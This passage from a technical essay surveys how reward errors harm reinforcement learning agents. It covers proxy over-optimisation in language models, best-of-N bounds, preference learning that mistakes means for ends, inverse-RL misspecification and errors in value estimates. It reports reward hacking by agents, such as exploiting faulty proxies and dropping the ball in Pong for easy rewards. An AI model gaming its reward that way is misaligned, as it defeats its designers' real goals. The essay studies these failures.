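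Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy. It was strongly positive in most cases, including some where the agent exploited the proxy, so the faulty proxies were not obviously bad. The correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for policies from early in training, as expected if training moves the agent towards the errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical example with the same pattern, in which a reward that looks predictive on the training data still lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

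Greater capability did not cause this harm with the other four proxies. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they also earned more points for passing checkpoints.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N selection (sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward).

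The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's responses have moved from the original model's. Under this formula, the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

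Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks were more likely to exploit the proxy. One possible reason is that the larger networks in the traffic task found a strategy that the smaller ones missed, whereas a language model of any size can already produce a wide range of responses.

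A made-up example of best-of-N selection shows how a rare error produces such a curve. Suppose 89% of a model's responses are ordinary, with a reward of 0.5, and 10% are good, with a reward of 1. The proxy scores both correctly. The remaining 1% are worthless, but the proxy gives them 1.1.

| N | Average proxy reward of the chosen response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
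| 10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

With a few candidates, selection mostly finds good responses. The true reward peaks at 0.77, at around N = 16 candidates. With a hundred candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is worthless, and if so, selection always picks a worthless one.

With other kinds of error, the true reward changes differently as candidates are added. If the proxy is too high by the same amount for every response, adding candidates never lowers the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and cites earlier work on best-of-N and similar methods that found several possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

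### Regret bounds for best-of-N

Huang and colleagues proved how bad best-of-N selection can get. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the original model's responses, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, their bound is

regret ≤ C/N + s√N

C is the same kind of ratio as before, but it now compares a good policy with the original model. It is large if the original model seldom produces good responses. The first term falls as N grows because more candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second term follows from the inequality for average errors, since best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as it was under the original model.

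With C = 10 and s = 0.01, the bound is lowest at about N = 160, where it is 0.19. At N = 10,000 it reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, even though the proxy is typically off by only 0.01 on the original model's responses. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret itself grows with √N. No selection method can avoid the problem entirely, because every method has a regret of at least a quarter of s√C in some cases. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while a more pessimistic selection rule avoided the decline.

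*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that stays finite however large N becomes. This is compatible with the earlier result because the bound uses the largest error on any response, ε, instead of the average error on typical responses. For unlimited N, the bound is never better than the 2ε that already follows from the direct argument for an agent that optimises the proxy exactly. A designer can estimate s from a sample of responses, but not ε, because the largest error may occur only on responses that the original model almost never produces.

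Aminian and colleagues also compared a strong and a weak reward model on the same task, using a language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality declined when N, the number of candidates, was large. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, reduced the decline.

More data for the proxy also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat selection as a choice among independent Gaussian rewards, as in the optimizer's curse, except that the chooser learns about the rewards only from M comparisons between pairs. They prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

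√(min(log M, K))

where K is the KL divergence from the original model. Optimising beyond a K of about log M adds nothing to the achievable gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for each proxy with up to 8,192 candidates. When the comparisons had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the square-root formula is right, 500 times as many comparisons raise the gain by only about 40%. These gains are also best cases, because the researchers used the gold model to find the best N for each proxy, which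 a designer without access to the true reward can't do.

### Errors that do no harm or speed up learning

The errors discussed so far attract the agent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some other errors make no difference and others help the agent learn faster. The paper studies policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps in the direction that raises its expected reward. Language models are usually trained this way in reinforcement learning.

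In the simplest version of their model, each possible output has its own number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the output more likely. During training,

growth rate of an output's logit = its probability × (its proxy reward − the current average proxy reward)

An output's logit grows quickly only if the output has an above-average reward and is already fairly likely. This can delay learning even when the reward is correct. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and many bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining probability. The average reward is −0.62. The best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre output, and the best one becomes less likely at first. Once the mediocre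 output dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and progress towards the best output is extremely slow.

Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, a reward error of 1.8. The average falls to −0.98, and the mediocre output's logit starts to shrink. The best output's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, so the error has made the best output easier to learn.

The categories depend on how each output's proxy reward compares with the average at the start of training, and on how likely the output is at that point.

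| Reward error | Main condition | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | None | Can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad output scores above the initial average but below the best one | It starts out more likely than the best output | Can slow learning |
| An output has a wrong score below the initial average | It is not the best output | Usually none |
| A very unlikely output has a wrong score | Training is short enough | Negligible |
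| A mediocre output scores too low | It starts out more likely than the best output | Can speed up learning |

Shang and colleagues prove that the beneficial error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. If that output starts with probability x, learning takes at least on the order of x^(−14/13) with the correct reward and at most on the order of 1/x with the faulty one. But ignoring constants, these bounds guarantee a relative speedup of only about 3 times when x is one in a million, although the speedup may be much larger in practice.

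Another test of the idea used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which had to follow two instructions at once. One proxy gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the stricter reward let it learn both. The opposite happened with some pairs of instructions, so knowing that one instruction is easier at the start is not enough to tell which reward is better.

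Predicting which errors matter is harder. The usual test of a reward model counts how often it ranks a better response above a worse one. Shang and colleagues changed the test to ignore mistakes among responses that score below average. They checked both versions on 13 reward models, using each model to train four language models. The new version usually predicted the improvement in true reward better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

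The theory covers a single choice with no later steps, and its reassuring results depend on gradual learning. An agent that solves the proxy exactly gains nothing from an error that only speeds up learning, and it loses the protection against errors on unlikely outputs. That protection is already limited in the theory, because the threshold for a negligible probability shrinks exponentially with training time. Best-of-N selection finds an erroneous output that has a probability of 1% after about a hundred samples. A planner that knows the transitions doesn't need to sample, so the robot with the two halls would go to the annexe even if only one in a million visits in the data was to the annexe.

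## How learning rewards from people mixes up means and ends

A long horizon multiplies reward errors. It can also cause them when an agent learns its reward from people's choices, because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health but an assistant assumes she likes the taste, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

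### The usual model of a choice

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their method assumes that a clip's score is the sum of its rewards, and that

probability of choosing clip A over clip B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

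A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the learned reward r̂ until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

Under this model, nothing that might happen after a clip ends can affect the choice. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example where that is implausible. A robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A the robot takes one step away from the treasure, and in clip B it takes two steps towards it. Clip A has the higher total reward, −1 against −2, but most people would choose B. Someone who believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left comes back on the right might choose A.

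Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring clips by the bootstrapped return instead:

score = sum of the rewards before the last state + V(last state)

Here V is the relative value the person assigns to the last state, whether or not they are right about what will follow.

### When the method learns value as reward

Suppose people choose by the bootstrapped return, but the learning method assumes summed rewards. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers the shortest useful clips, which show single moves from the same state s to two different states, x and y. The person scores them r(s) + V(x) and r(s) + V(y), while the method scores them r̂(s) + r̂(x) and r̂(s) + r̂(y). The starting state cancels in both cases, so with unlimited data the method fits the choices perfectly by setting

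r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y)

If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, r̂ is the value function plus a constant, which is conflation of degree β = 1. Testing r̂ on more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the error, because r̂ predicts them all as well as possible. The choices do not depend directly on the true reward r, so even a method that assumed the bootstrapped return could recover r from these comparisons only if it also knew the transition probabilities and could rely on the person's V.

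Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state example, assuming that the person's V is correct. With M = 20 and p = 1/100, the learned reward is 18.6 at the instrumental goal and 19.8 at the terminal goal, counted from the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns 18.6 per step, while round trips earn only (18.6 + 19.8)/102 = 0.38. The agent therefore stays, at a true reward of −1 per step. The same thing happens whenever

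M > (1 + p + p²)/(1 − p²)

This condition doesn't require a large M or a small p. With M = 3 and p = 1/2, a round trip takes only four steps on average. The learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2.5, so under the proxy, round trips earn 3.5/4 = 0.875 per step, less than the 1 per step earned by staying at the instrumental goal.

Longer clips contain more rewards but still only one final value. Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to be a mixture of reward and value in that case, and the failure to persist, but they don't prove it. A simple case shows how the mixture depends on the length. If a clip shows the agent staying in one state for k steps, the person's score contains k − 1 rewards and one value. The method spreads this score evenly over the k steps, which gives

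r̂ = (1 − 1/k) r + (1/k) V

The degree of conflation is therefore 1/k. If the same mixture applies to the terminal goal, ten-step clips produce the β = 0.1 proxy that made the agent get stuck. With the earlier threshold for β of about 0.06 (M = 20 and p = 1/100), clips of about 17 steps would be long enough to prevent this. People have to watch longer clips when the final reward is rarer. With the threshold of 0.002 (M = 1,000 and p = 1/1,000), the clips would have to be 500 steps long.

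### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy solve this by fitting r̂ and V at the same time. They prove that if the two together reproduce all of a person's preferences between clips, then r̂ alone ranks long-run outcomes as the person does, even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. The proof assumes that the person expects the events in a clip to have only a temporary effect on the future.

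The test used a five-by-five grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. One simulated person understood that the walls blocked the robot, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on every corner. The method recovered the same reward from both people using clips of three states, with a typical error of 0.1 after about 15,000 comparisons.

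That is a lot of comparisons for 25 states, and long horizons make the problem harder. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the person's V by 2, 4 or 8, learning slowed down considerably, because differences in value increasingly outweighed the rewards in the clips. Learning sped up again when they compared only clips that end in the same state, because V then cancels. Both simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people do.

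### When the confusion does little harm

The advantage of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, noted that an agent can use the advantage as its reward without any change in the best policies. The Bellman equation explains why:

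Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V*(next state) − V*(s)

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V*.

If the environment has no randomness and the person understands it, the advantages in a clip add up to the bootstrapped return minus the value of the first state, up to a constant that depends only on the clip's length. What the method learns therefore depends largely on whether people judge how much the agent's position improved or how good it looks at the end. If they judge improvement, the method can learn the advantage, which is harmless. If they judge the final position, the learned reward moves towards V, and the agent may reach a promising position and stay there. To learn the advantage, the reward model must also be able to represent improvement, which a function of the current state alone, as in Theorem 2, generally can't do.

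Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations of choice and learning method recover a reward that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data.

| The person chooses by | Method assumes summed reward | Method assumes summed advantage | Method assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summed advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
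| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The advantage is a safe reward only if the method learns it accurately. Marklund and colleagues report that agents in Knox and colleagues' experiments did poorly on a set of tasks with a definite end when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

Even a constant error can cause this. In the three-cell corridor at γ = 0.99, bumping the wall has an advantage of −0.0098. If the learned advantage is 0.02 too high everywhere, bumping the wall forever is worth 0.0102 × 100 = 1.02, while walking to the charger, which ends the run, is worth 0.06. Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal the error, because the error adds the same amount to both scores. If the robot took the action with the highest learned advantage in each cell, without adding up future advantages, it would go to the charger as intended.

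### Learned rewards in video games

The agent that stopped at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues' *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine games, using recorded expert play and rewards learned from comparisons. They also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the new agents' predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores fell.

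The ladder is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because the frozen reward models apparently learned from a program. It compared the points scored in 25-step clips and did not account for what came after a clip. The error more likely comes from poorly timed rewards. A comparison shows which clip earned more points but not which step earned them, so the reward model may also give credit to the steps just before. Ibarz and colleagues note that agents can exploit badly timed rewards. This still confuses means and ends, but the confusion comes from the learning method and spans less than two seconds of play.

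In an earlier study, Christiano and colleagues found that simulated robots learned slightly better from 1,400 comparisons than from the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Marklund and Van Roy take this as a sign that people's choices depend on anticipated reward, but the same caution applies here because a program, rather than a person, made the comparisons.

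The runs with human judges are better evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told the judges to consider only what they saw in each clip. Yet in Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In games that require a lot of exploration, the judge preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

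Such preferences may come partly from the instructions. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Breakout list hitting the ball with the paddle as one example of good play.

Rewarding the means can also help. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score.

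Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. If comparisons continue during training, a judge can mark down an exploit once the agent starts using it often.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe how it can mistake means for ends. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small mistakes about how the person pursues it can bring its accuracy below 99%.

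The longer the plan, the higher the probability the correct explanation must give each day's action to fit the record better than the wrong one. Suppose the wrong explanation gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, including day 100, when the person does something else. The correct explanation makes the whole record more probable only if it gives each day's action a probability of more than about 95%, on average. If the plan lasts ten days and the wrong explanation gives the boring task 90% each day, the threshold is about 72%. For a thousand-day plan and 99.9%, it is about 99.2%.

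Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more detail. For example, the way a student works through a textbook may fit studying for an exam better than loving textbooks, so a model that includes the exam should predict the details better. They agree this is reasonable, but reply that models with the right structure don't always predict best. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the most successful language models they knew of treated text as a simple sequence.

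The available data make long-term plans even harder to detect. Online services have many short records of different people, and even their long records leave out most of what happens offline. Such data might show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the job that followed.

The timing of a person's actions can also mislead a method that learns rewards from behaviour. In another of their examples, someone has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. A rational person would start at once or not at all, so after six days without work, a method that assumes near-rational behaviour is very confident that the person doesn't care about the paper. A method that allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the immediate present, never reaches that conclusion.

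### How wrong the inferred reward can be

Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a method that infers rewards from behaviour can easily assume the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward can, in the worst case, be as far from the true reward as an unrelated one. On their scale, two rewards are 0 apart when they rank all policies the same way, 1 apart when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 apart when the rewards are unrelated.

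The cause is potential-based shaping. Behaviour can't reveal whether a reward contains a shaping term, but the term cancels at only one discount factor.

For example, suppose an expert with γ = 0.9 walks to the charger in the three-cell corridor, and the method assumes γ = 0.89. It could infer the true reward plus a shaping term with a potential of −100 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. The inferred reward would then be 100 for stepping right from cell 1 and 11 for bumping the wall.

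| Discount factor | Value of walking to the charger from cell 1 | Value of bumping the wall forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 100.79 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100.81 | 110 |

The inferred reward explains the expert's behaviour at γ = 0.89, but a robot that plans with the correct discount factor never charges. If the assumed discount factor were 0.899, a potential of −1,000 would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about the transition probabilities. Mistakes about the randomness of the person's choices do no harm in two standard models of behaviour.

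Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a nearly correct model of a person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then prove a bound for better-behaved cases:

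expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The average error is the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed choices, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once increasing a reward parameter has made an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely. The bound also requires that only one set of parameters fits the data best.

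For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the average error by a multiple of

|assumed γ − true γ| / [(1 − assumed γ)(1 − true γ)]

This bound is the difference between the two effective horizons. Assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the effective horizon by 0.9 steps, but assuming 0.98 instead of 0.99 changes it by 50. The same 0.01 error therefore makes the bound 55 times larger in the second case. For wrong transition probabilities, the bound contains the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma.

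The experiments used small grids and the game Lunar Lander, with simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the environment or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed model got closer to the person's behaviour. The same was true for a policy that imitated ten real players, who tended to crash the lander because they misjudged gravity.

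The method had to infer only one number in each of these experiments, either the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the reward can be any function of the state, action and next state, so it can include large shaping terms. This difference largely explains why the two papers reach such different conclusions. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid their worst case, as long as the true reward is still one of those allowed.

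They also criticise Hong and colleagues' conditions, because in most real problems many rewards fit the data equally well. A neural network that can represent almost any reward is unlikely to meet the uniqueness condition. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity, and warn that someone who relies on the bound in such a case could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

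## Errors added by learning and by searching ahead

Most of the results so far assume that the agent computes values from its reward by solving the Bellman equation exactly. In practice, it learns from limited samples, stores its values in a network that can't represent them perfectly, and searches only some way ahead. These limits add errors of their own, which can be much larger than the reward error.

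### How one wrong reward spreads

Suppose the robot in the three-cell corridor already has the correct estimates of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 when a fault makes the charger register a reward of 1.2 instead of 1. The robot keeps walking right from cell 1 and updating its estimates by temporal-difference learning, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

On the first walk, only the estimate for cell 3 changes, rising from 1 to 1.1, halfway to its target of 1.2. On the second walk, the target for cell 2 is 0 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so its estimate rises from 0.9 to 0.945. On the third walk, the target for cell 1 is 0.9 × 0.945 = 0.851, so its estimate rises from 0.81 to 0.830. The reward for leaving cell 1 was correctly 0 each time, so the error reached cell 1 only through the estimate for cell 2.

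If E(s) is the error in the estimate for state s, each update changes it by the rule

E(s) ← E(s) + α [ δ + γE(next state) − E(s) ]

This is temporal-difference learning with δ as the reward. The table compares the faulty charger case with one in which every reward is correct but the robot's estimate for cell 3 starts 0.2 too high.

| Walks | Errors in cells 1, 2 and 3, faulty charger | Errors in cells 1, 2 and 3, wrong starting estimate |
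|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.09, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.045, 0.15 | 0.041, 0.09, 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.020, 0.09, 0.175 | 0.061, 0.068, 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.153, 0.178, 0.200 | 0.007, 0.002, 0.0002 |

Bootstrapping spreads both errors backwards. The wrong starting estimate distorts the estimate for cell 1 at first, but repeated updates with correct rewards gradually remove this error. The reward error persists because every walk adds it again.

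### When every sweep adds an error

A learner that can't store a separate value for every state makes a new approximation error each time it updates. Suppose that an agent runs value iteration and that each sweep stores values that are wrong by up to ξ. The argument that bounds the effect of a reward error also works here, so after many sweeps the value error is at most ξ/(1−γ). Singh and Yee's bound for an agent that acts greedily on approximate values then gives

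regret ≤ 2γξ/(1−γ)²

For ξ = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. Scherrer and Lesner (2012) show in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that it is tight.

Their example extends the two rooms in which a robot waits forever at −0.18 per step because it values its current room 0.1 too high and the next one 0.1 too low. It adds a long row of rooms behind the first. In each room the robot can wait, at a penalty, or move one room forward without penalty. Moving is always best, and every true value is 0. The first sweep produces the two estimates above. The second passes them one room back and adds a new error to each, so each is off by 0.19. After k sweeps at γ = 0.9, each is off by 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The penalties are set so that waiting and moving look equally good in the room the errors have reached, and a robot that breaks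 the tie by waiting stays there forever. It loses 1.8 after one sweep, 3.42 after two, and after many sweeps close to 18, the bound for ξ = 0.1.

This can happen only if the errors move back exactly one room per sweep with the right signs. I would not expect ordinary approximation errors to do this, but the definition of ξ allows it.

Scherrer and Lesner also found a simple fix. The agent keeps the greedy policy from every sweep and runs these policies from newest to oldest, one step each, then starts again from the newest. In the row of rooms, the newest policy makes the robot wait once. The policy before it waits only in a different room, so the robot moves on and loses at most 1.8 instead of 18. In general, the bound falls to 2γξ/(1−γ). *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extended the result to a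 broader family of algorithms.

If the reward is wrong as well, the two kinds of error enter differently. The agent's policy may fall short of the best proxy value by the amount above, and the earlier bound for an agent that hasn't fully optimised its proxy gives

regret ≤ 2ε/(1−γ) + 2γξ/(1−γ)²

With ε and ξ both at 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 2 and the second is 198. Over a long horizon, approximation errors can therefore do far more harm than reward errors of the same size. However, a bigger network or more computation can reduce ξ but not ε.

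### A good fit that learning misses

A learner can do poorly even when its network could represent the true values closely. Van Roy (2006) shows this in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, for a learner that divides the states into groups and stores one value per group.

A simplified version of the example has two hubs, A and B. Many side rooms lead to A, and moving from any of them to A gives a reward of −1. Many other side rooms lead to B, and moving from any of them to B gives a reward of +1. A robot in A stays there and earns nothing. A robot in B can move to A for free or stay in B at a penalty. Both hubs therefore have a true value of 0, while the side rooms have a true value of −1 if they lead to A and +1 if they lead to B. If the learner stores one number for A and its side rooms and another for B and its side rooms, the best choices are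 −0.5 for the first group and +0.5 for the second, which are never off by more than 0.5.

At γ = 0.9, value iteration that weights all rooms equally ends up near −10 and +10 instead. The side rooms greatly outnumber the hub, so the update for A's group is close to

value = −1 + 0.9 × value

Because hub A shares its value with the side rooms, the update treats arriving there as arriving in another side room, followed by another −1. With these values, a robot in hub B accepts a penalty of up to 18 per step to avoid moving to A, and loses up to 180. With the best-fitting values, it would accept at most 0.9 per step.

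If the learner instead weights each room by how often the robot visits it, the hubs get most of the weight, both values are close to 0, and the robot moves to A. Temporal-difference learning along the agent's own path produces this weighting automatically. Van Roy proves that this weighting removes a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the bound on average loss. However, the weights depend on the policy and the policy depends on the values, so learning is not guaranteed to converge.

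### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning, a widely used form of temporal-difference learning, updates towards the target

r + γ max Q(next state, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The estimates inside the maximum contain errors, and picking the highest one favours positive errors, as in the optimizer's curse. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

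Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. If m actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −x and x, the target is too high by an average of

γx(m−1)/(m+1)

With five actions, x = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.066. If it recurs at every step, it acts like a reward error of that size, and the value error can approach 6.6.

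Sparse rewards make this worse, because neighbouring states far from the goal have nearly equal values. In an unfavourable case that Thrun and Schwartz analyse, an agent with five actions can learn a 60-step path to a single reward of 1 only if x is below about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. When they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, even with the most successful of six approximation methods. With one of the neural networks, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no run could earn more than 1.

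Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* remedies this by keeping two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience. The first set picks the action and the second supplies its value. If an action looks good in the first set because of a chance error, there is no reason to expect the same error in the second.

For example, suppose there are two actions, and each estimate is too high by 1 or too low by 1 with equal probability.

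| True values of the two actions | Correct maximum | Average with one set of estimates | Average with two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, a single set gives −1 a quarter of the time, when both estimates are too low, and +1 otherwise. In the second row, the first set picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so the average with two sets is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The double estimator's average can thus be too low, but never too high. In the third row, the gap is too large for the errors to matter.

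In one of van Hasselt's tests, an agent playing roulette could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or stop playing for $0. With γ = 0.95, after 100,000 rounds in which the agent updated every action, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. An agent that acted on these values would never stop betting, though its expected discounted loss would be only about $1.05. Double Q-learning got close to the correct values much sooner. In a small maze with noisy rewards, double Q-learning's values were not much more accurate than Q-learning's, but its policy was clearly better.

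The same bias appears with deep networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) studied DQN, a Q-learning program that played Atari games, and found overestimates in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the value estimates began to rise sharply, but in Pong the agent played perfectly despite slight overestimates. Using a version of the double estimator raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

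A second set of estimates removes only the errors that the two sets don't share. If the wall sensor registers 0.12 for every bump, both sets include that error, so using one to check the other doesn't correct the value of standing at the wall.

### Searching ahead with a wrong reward

Many agents combine a value function with search. Before each move, the agent simulates every sequence of h actions, adds up the rewards along the way, and uses its value estimate for the final state, the leaf. If the transitions are correct, the rewards are wrong by up to ε and the leaf values by up to η, then

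value error ≤ ε(1−γʰ)/(1−γ) + γʰη

The first term is the discounted sum of h reward errors, and the second is the leaf error, discounted by h steps. As in the earlier bound for Q*, choosing the best sequence adds nothing to the largest error. Rearranging gives

value error ≤ ε/(1−γ) + γʰ [ η − ε/(1−γ) ]

so deeper search moves the bound towards ε/(1−γ), from whichever side it starts. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

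| Steps of search | Poorly learned leaf values, η = 5 | Exact values for the proxy, η = 1 | Correct leaf values, η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.99 |

Search helps a lot when the agent has learned its values badly, but it makes no difference when the leaf values already solve the Bellman equation for the proxy reward. Searching h steps applies that equation h times, which returns the same values and the same choice for every h. So a robot that has learned the optimal values for its faulty reward still stands at the wall, however far ahead it searches.

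When the leaf values are correct, deeper search can turn a good decision into a bad one. Suppose a robot in cell 2 has the correct leaf values at γ = 0.9, but its wall sensor registers a reward of 0.12 for every bump. Going to the charger is worth 0.9. If the robot searches seven steps ahead, the best plan that begins by turning back has a proxy value of 0.89, so the robot goes to the charger. An eighth step allows one more bump, which raises the proxy value of turning back to 0.91, so the robot turns back and never charges.

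A learned transition model adds another error at each step of the search. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent to predict how much model error it would accumulate from each state and to rely less on long simulations where it predicted a large error. In a maze where the model was perfect in three rooms and wrong in the fourth, the value estimates diverged when every simulation had the same length. The adaptive agent did better than both an agent with fixed-length simulations and one that used no model. It could measure the model's error by comparing the predicted next state with the real one, which isn't possible for reward errors.

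### Why deeper search can make play worse

Much of the confidence in deep search comes from board games. Zuckerman et al. report that in all popular games, programs that searched deeper almost always played better. The reward in these games, a win or a loss, exactly matches the designer's goal, so only the leaf values are wrong. In that case, searching deeper always reduces the worst-case error allowed by the bound, but this doesn't guarantee better decisions.

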